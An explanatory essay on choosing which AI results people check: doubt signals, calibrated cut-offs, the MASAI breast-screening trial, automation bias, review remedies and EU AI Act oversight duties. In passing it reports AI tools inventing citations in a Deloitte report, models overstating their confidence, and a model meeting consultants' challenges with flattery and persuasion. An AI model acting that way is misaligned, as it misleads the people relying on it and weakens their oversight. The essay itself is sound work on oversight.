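Checking a random sample of results lets a team estimate how many are wrong, but removes only the errors in the sample. To remove more errors with the same effort, the team can rank results by a *doubt signal*, any score that tends to be higher for wrong results than for right ones. It then accepts the results with the lowest scores and sends the rest to a person to check. The share it accepts is the *coverage*, and the error rate among the accepted results is the *selective risk*. If the signal is useful, the selective risk falls as the team accepts fewer results; otherwise, it is the same at every coverage.

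*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives a small example with 100 test items. A model answered each item four times, and its most common answer was right on 62 items. The researchers combined seven easily computed signals into one score, including how many of the answers agreed and how long they were. The counts below follow from the reported accuracies.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Errors escalated |
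|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 50 | 50% | 3 | 6% | 35 |
| Safest 75 | 75% | 22 | 29% | 16 |
| All 100 | 100% | 38 | 38% | 0 |

By reviewing half of the answers, a person would see 35 of the 38 errors. A random half would contain about 19.

The selective risk of 29% at 75% coverage is an average over answers with very different error rates. Of the 25 answers that separate the first two rows, 19 (76%) were wrong. A team deciding whether to accept these 25 should use that 76% in the cost rule, not the average for everything it accepts. The score was also useless for ranking the more doubtful half, since the 25 answers it rated worst contained fewer errors (16) than these 25.

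These numbers are rough because the sample is small. Three errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The sample also can't show how many errors the signal will miss on other tasks. Agreement between runs, one of the seven signals, doesn't expose an error that the model repeats every time.

Other signals of which results a person should check take more work to produce. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defends an answer while another looks for weaknesses and then accepts, challenges or rejects it. An automatic check can also provide a signal. One such check certified about a quarter of the numbers in AI-written papers and left the rest for people.

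### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

A team that wants at most 10% of its accepted results to be wrong could label some examples and choose the loosest cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted examples below 10%. The error rate on new results will often be higher than 10%, because the cut-off may have met the target on the labelled examples by chance.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that allows for luck and applies it to language models that judge which of two AI answers people would prefer. People first label a random *calibration set*. The method starts with a strict cut-off and loosens it step by step. At each step it calculates an upper bound on the error rate, using the same kind of arithmetic as for a clean sample, and it stops before the bound exceeds the target.

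Here is an invented calibration set of 500 results, with a target of 10% and bounds that hold with 90% confidence.

| Accept if the score is at least | Results accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% | 11.1% |

The method chooses 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is still below 10%, but the true rate might not be.

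Jung and colleagues compared approaches using data on which summaries people preferred. They wanted the model to agree with most human annotators at least 90% of the time, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Approach | Average coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Trust GPT-4 whenever its confidence score is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Choose the cut-off by GPT-4's observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
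| Choose it by the upper bound, starting with cheaper models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The method met the target at least 90% of the time, as intended. It also saved money by using a small model first and moving to a larger one only when the small model's score was too low. GPT-4 made fewer than half of the accepted judgements.

Many of the related techniques called *conformal* methods keep the error rate below the target on average over all the calibration sets that a team might have drawn. A team with an unlucky set can still exceed the target. Jung and colleagues' bound limits how often that happens.

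A guarantee of this kind applies to results as a group, as a test record does, so the error rate on unusual cases can still be high. It also sets no minimum for the share of results the method accepts, and with a poor signal the method keeps the error rate down by accepting almost nothing. The guarantee requires as many checked results as any other sample would, so a team needs tens of thousands of them to certify an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

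The guarantee no longer holds when new results come from a different source than the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change of source by calibrating on text from some models and judging text from others, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. That is encouraging, but a new subject or a user trying to deceive the system could be a much larger change. A team should collect a new calibration set after any such change, and should not keep adjusting its signal on an old set until the numbers look good.

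Jung and colleagues' method is also limited by its labels. It guarantees agreement with people, which is the right target for predicting preferences. But if the people who label the calibration set believe a false claim, the method will certify results that repeat it.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to identify doubtful answers is to ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage with each answer. Recent studies suggest that these percentages are unreliable. In an audit of five models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy. One of the models, Google's small Gemma-3-4B, was right only 16% of the time. Some answers did not include a confidence figure that a program could read.

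An overconfident model's scores can still separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model assigned 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, the percentages would be badly wrong, but a cut-off at 97% would separate the answers perfectly. Jung and colleagues' method can use such scores because it calculates the cut-off from labelled results rather than assuming the percentages are accurate.

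A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to which of its answers are better. Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo how sure it was of its judgements. When one judgement that people agreed with was compared with one they rejected, the model had been more confident in the first only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to 72–76% when they instead showed the model examples of several annotators' preferences and measured confidence by how far the resulting predictions agreed. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and preferences are harder to predict than facts, so newer models may do better on other tasks.

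*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of reasoning models tends to cluster around a few values. If a model assigns 95% confidence to nine answers in ten, no confidence cut-off can separate which of those nine to check and which to accept. The clustering is also hard to correct with reinforcement learning, which can reward only what the model produces. If a model almost never states 60%, training has few chances to reward it for doing so. The paper proposes first teaching the model to use a wider range of values, then rewarding accurate ones.

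It is less clear why the percentages are poor. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. That can't be the whole explanation, because models seem to hold better information about their accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the internal activity of the models it tested. This signal was almost unrelated to the activity behind the models' stated confidence. Adjusting that activity to match the accuracy signal made the stated percentages much more accurate. Like probes, this adjustment requires access to the model's internals.

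*I-CALM* (2026) treats a model's stated confidence as useful but imperfect, and cites evidence that models may report low confidence and still answer when declining would be better. The team should therefore use a cut-off it has tested to decide which results to escalate, rather than leave that decision to the model.

### A trial of targeted review

The best test of targeted review is the Swedish MASAI trial, which studied whether an AI system could decide which breast-screening X-rays need a second reader. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every woman's X-rays, although fewer than 1% of the women have cancer and many countries are short of radiologists.

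*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

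| Risk score | Readers | Other help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | None |
| 8–9 | One | Marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Marks on suspicious areas |
| Top of the range, about the riskiest 1% | Two | Marks, and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false |

*Recalling* a woman means calling her back for more tests. The radiologists could see the risk scores, but they first read the images without the marks and then switched the marks on. In practice, 7.2% of the examinations scored 10.

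| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. They still used their own judgment, recalling only 39% of the women in the highest-risk category despite the instruction to recall them.

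These figures leave out the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. To find those, the researchers waited two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 with AI and 93 without.

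This result does not establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" in the university's headline. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the fall nonsignificant. The researchers set out to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded.

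*Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers, both those found at screening and interval cancers, that screening caught. It was 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262/(262 + 93), or 73.8%, without, a statistically significant difference. But screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them earlier may still help, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which makes it less likely that harmless cancers explain much of the gain.

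The trial can't show that triage alone caused the improvement, because the AI also marked suspicious areas and the radiologists knew the scores. It tested one program with one make of X-ray machine, and the radiologists were mostly very experienced. A person still read every examination, so the results support replacing the second reader with an AI score for low-risk cases, but not removing both readers.

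### Why some accepted results still need a check

MASAI could count the missed cancers because Sweden registers cancer diagnoses, including those of women whom screening had cleared. Most teams that use AI have no such registry. If they check only the results their doubt signal flags, they learn nothing about errors among the others, so they can't calculate their selective risk.

Every signal misses some errors. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers from screening with three-dimensional breast X-rays. An AI model had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. Radiologists who re-examined the images judged that 19 of the cancers had not been visible, so neither a better cut-off nor a second reader would have found them. The study selected cancers that screening had missed, so it doesn't show how often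 screening misses cancers.

A signal can also get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a system produces 10,000 results a month and reviewers can check 1,000. They could check the 1,000 that the signal ranks as most doubtful, or the 900 most doubtful and a random 100 of the remaining 9,100. Suppose also that a model update raises the error rate among those 9,100 from 1% to 5%, or from about 90 errors to about 450. Reviewers who check only the most doubtful results may not notice the change. If the team investigates whenever the random 100 contain three or more errors, it has an 88% chance of investigating in the first month after the update, and about an 8% chance of a false alarm in a month when the error rate is still 1%.

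The random checks replace reviews that would have found more errors. If 5% of the 100 results they displace are wrong, the team misses about five errors to find one. This is worthwhile because the random checks provide the team's only estimate of the error rate among the results that nobody reads, although one month's sample is small. If all 100 randomly checked results are correct, that supports an error rate below about 3%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes three such months with no change in the system.

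Reviewers should not know which results come from the random sample. Forrest warns that people may be biased in how they mark documents if they know that every one has already been rejected, and reviewers who know that a result has a safe score may expect it to be right. Mixing the two kinds of result, as the Illinois court required, avoids this.

An error in the random sample deserves more attention than one among the escalated results, because it represents about 91 others that the team has accepted and the signal failed to flag it. Before correcting it, the reviewer should look for other accepted results that share its features and send those to a person too.

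## When is a human sign-off more than a formality?

Choosing which results a person should check helps only if that person catches the errors. In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte about a computer system that automates welfare penalties. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by a law professor at his own university. The book did not exist, and neither did several other sources. Observer notes that the report also contained a fabricated quote from a court judgment, and that Deloitte reportedly refunded part of its fee. A corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI tool. Neither Deloitte nor the department that commissioned the report had caught the invented sources before publication, although anyone could have discovered the problem by looking them up.

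A sign-off is informative only if a wrong result is less likely to get one than a right result.

### Following a wrong suggestion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias can lead people to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and to act on its wrong advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the best-known explanation, from a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They traced automation bias and complacency to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

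*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how this bias affected 27 radiologists. They rated how suspicious breast X-rays looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read descriptions of 15 invented cases. Each case came with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, which was correct for some trainees and wrong for others. The table shows how often the radiologists in the first study rated the X-rays correctly and how often the trainees in the second chose the right next step for the patient.

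| Readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

These drops overstate the harm, because they include the loss of correct advice as well as the damage from wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates the two by comparing readings with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of brain scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when the AI had marked a false finding. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each group made only 30 such readings.

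Dratsch's result is also unusually large. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

Experience seems to help, but not reliably. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks that resembled their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Yet Dratsch's most experienced radiologists were also doing a familiar task, and they still misread most of the X-rays that came with a wrong suggestion. The advanced trainees may have done better because they could work out the answer from written findings, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret an image.

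Reviewers also reject correct AI results. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Making reviewers more suspicious of all AI results could therefore replace false acceptances with false rejections.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reviewer who has just approved 99 right results will probably expect the hundredth to be right too. A related problem in visual search is the *prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and want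 more evidence before they report one.

Suppose reviewers of AI results missed errors at the same rates.

| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 results | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The best system is still the safest, because only three of its errors get through. But the reviewer misses 30% of its errors, about four times the rate for the worst system, and reads 143 results for every error caught. A manager who had tested reviewers on a batch in which half the results were wrong would expect them to miss only 7%. Many experiments on AI advice use such batches, so they may overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in ordinary work.

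Checking a contract differs from searching a picture, and the rates may differ too, but there is another reason to expect the same trend. A better system probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the rest are likely to be harder to recognise, even for a careful reviewer.

### When the pair does worse than one alone

Adding a human check can make results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

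The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people did better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

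People who are good at a task also seem to know when to overrule the AI. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews will often overrule the AI when it is right.

Doctors have shown a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that a trial published that year found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion first or second, but doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

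These results don't show that people should stop checking. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most let people replace the AI's answer with their own. If a reviewer can only approve a result or send it for another check, a mistaken objection wastes time but doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. That arrangement suits reviewers who are weaker than the system overall but can recognise some of its errors.

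### Why people skip the check

Reviewers at work can approve a result without reading it, whereas in an experiment they at least look at each case. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested a tool that searches for research papers and drafts a review of them. The tool stops at several points and continues only when the user approves. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a scale of 1 to 5, 22 chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

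The study by Islam and colleagues shows that a required approval does not by itself make people feel they need to verify the text. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of the participants would let unchecked text stand, but their question doesn't quite establish this, because a person can trust a report and still check it before publication. The study didn't record what participants checked, and none of them completed a real review.

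Le and Kunz (*When humans stop thinking*, 2026) asked why service workers skip such checks. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants in all. In one, participants approved or rejected four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. One post wrongly said the shop was open around the clock, and another promised free shipping on every order rather than only those over $50. Some participants had to justify their decisions to a manager, while others could send the posts straight to the client. People who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on a measure of complacency, and those with higher scores were more likely to accept the wrong posts.

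In another experiment, about a refund request, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the procedure was complicated and participants had other urgent work. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of divided attention. But the analyses compare people by how accountable they felt, not by the instructions they received. Careful people may feel more accountable, so the results are weaker evidence that a manager's review would make a careless person check.

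When the sender skips the check, someone else may have to do it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described colleagues passing on AI work for the recipient to verify or redo. One complained about emails with a note asking the reader to check the AI-generated content: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

### Five remedies and their costs

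One way to make reviewers think is to have them judge the case before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. One of the other designs made people wait for the AI's suggestion, and the other made them ask to see it. These *cognitive forcing* designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

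Islam and colleagues call their checkpoints a form of cognitive forcing, but they acknowledge that a user can pass each one with a single confirmation, without thinking. They suggest making the user open a cited source or confirm particular claims at the stages where an error would do most harm. Making a first judgement is practical for an X-ray but not for a 60-page report. For a long report, the reviewer can write down a rough estimate of the main figures before opening it, then investigate any large difference from the reported figures.

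*Planted errors* show whether reviewers are catching anything. In airport security, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they found them. Suppose a team adds 40 wrong results to 1,000 real ones, and the reviewer catches 28 of the 40 and finds 7 errors among the real results. If planted and real errors are equally hard to find, the reviewer catches about 70% of them, so the real results contained about ten errors and about three got through. Planting errors also raises the share of results that are wrong from about 1% to almost 5%, so the reviewer sees errors more often.

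Planted errors also give reviewers feedback, which they rarely get from ordinary work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiments in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. Only 10 of the 74 studies had told any participants the right answer after each case. When people got both AI explanations and this feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one alone, by 0.31. The advantage with feedback could be due to chance, and no study had varied the feedback itself, so its benefit needs a direct test.

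Planting errors takes work, and the team has to remove every one before anyone uses the results. If the planted errors are easier to find than real ones, the reviewer's score will be too high.

Reviewers also need *independent access to the evidence*. In the document-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who could open the article accepted far fewer wrong answers than those who had only the AI's explanation, but they took longer. Asking the AI to defend its answer is a poor substitute. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and it responded with flattery and further attempts to persuade them.

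For a human sign-off to be more than a formality, both checking the result and correcting it have to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people correcting an AI's labels were less likely to fix a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. If approving a result takes one click but rejecting it means filling out a form, reviewers will be more likely to approve wrong results.

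A *limit on volume* protects the time each check needs. A reviewer with 420 results and seven hours has one minute for each. A limit of 84 results would allow five minutes each, but the team would have to delay the other 336, accept them unchecked or hire more people. The refund experiment suggests that a heavy workload makes complacency worse, but it didn't test a limit. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, so five minutes per result may not solve the problem.

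The evidence is thinnest for *power to reject*, which none of these experiments varied, so the case for it is mostly logical. If a manager will release the product whatever the reviewer decides, even a careful review can't stop an error from being released. A team can check its own practice by counting how often reviewers reject results and tracking what happens next. Giving reviewers this power causes delays, including delays to correct results that they reject by mistake.

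### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate, to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
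- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system.

When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

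These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The article does well at covering the power to reject AI results, but awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a small pilot, found that trying to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand made no significant difference to their errors. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Unless regulators decide that "effectively" requires such a test, a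 company could give its staff every ability on the list and never measure whether they use them.

### Who answers for the result?

One argument for a human sign-off is that somebody has to answer for the result, and an AI system can't. *HAIF* (2026), a proposal for organising teams that use AI, argues that informal rules leave responsibility unclear when something goes wrong. Observer gives the example of a failed product launch, where the manager can blame the tool and the executive can blame the analysis. On this view, the person who signs should understand the result well enough to defend it. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their decisions can also reduce automation bias.

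The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger in this arrangement in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers. In a 2022 survey of 41 policies on government algorithms, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that requiring it makes flawed algorithms look acceptable.

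Accountability can make people more careful, but it can't give them time, evidence or expertise. It is reasonable to blame a reviewer who had all three and approved an invented source without looking it up. If the reviewer had one minute and no access to the source, whoever set up the review is mainly responsible. Requiring a second sign-off doesn't necessarily help. In another of Le and Kunz's experiments, complacent people were even less willing to check the AI's work when the task was shared with a team.

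Requiring every signer to understand the whole result would also rule out much ordinary work, including the scientific collaborations that Hardwig described. It is more realistic to have signers state what they checked. "I compared every total with the accounts and looked up all 40 sources, but did not check the legal analysis" is more useful than "approved". The signer is then answerable for the totals and sources, and the organisation knows that somebody else has to check the legal analysis.
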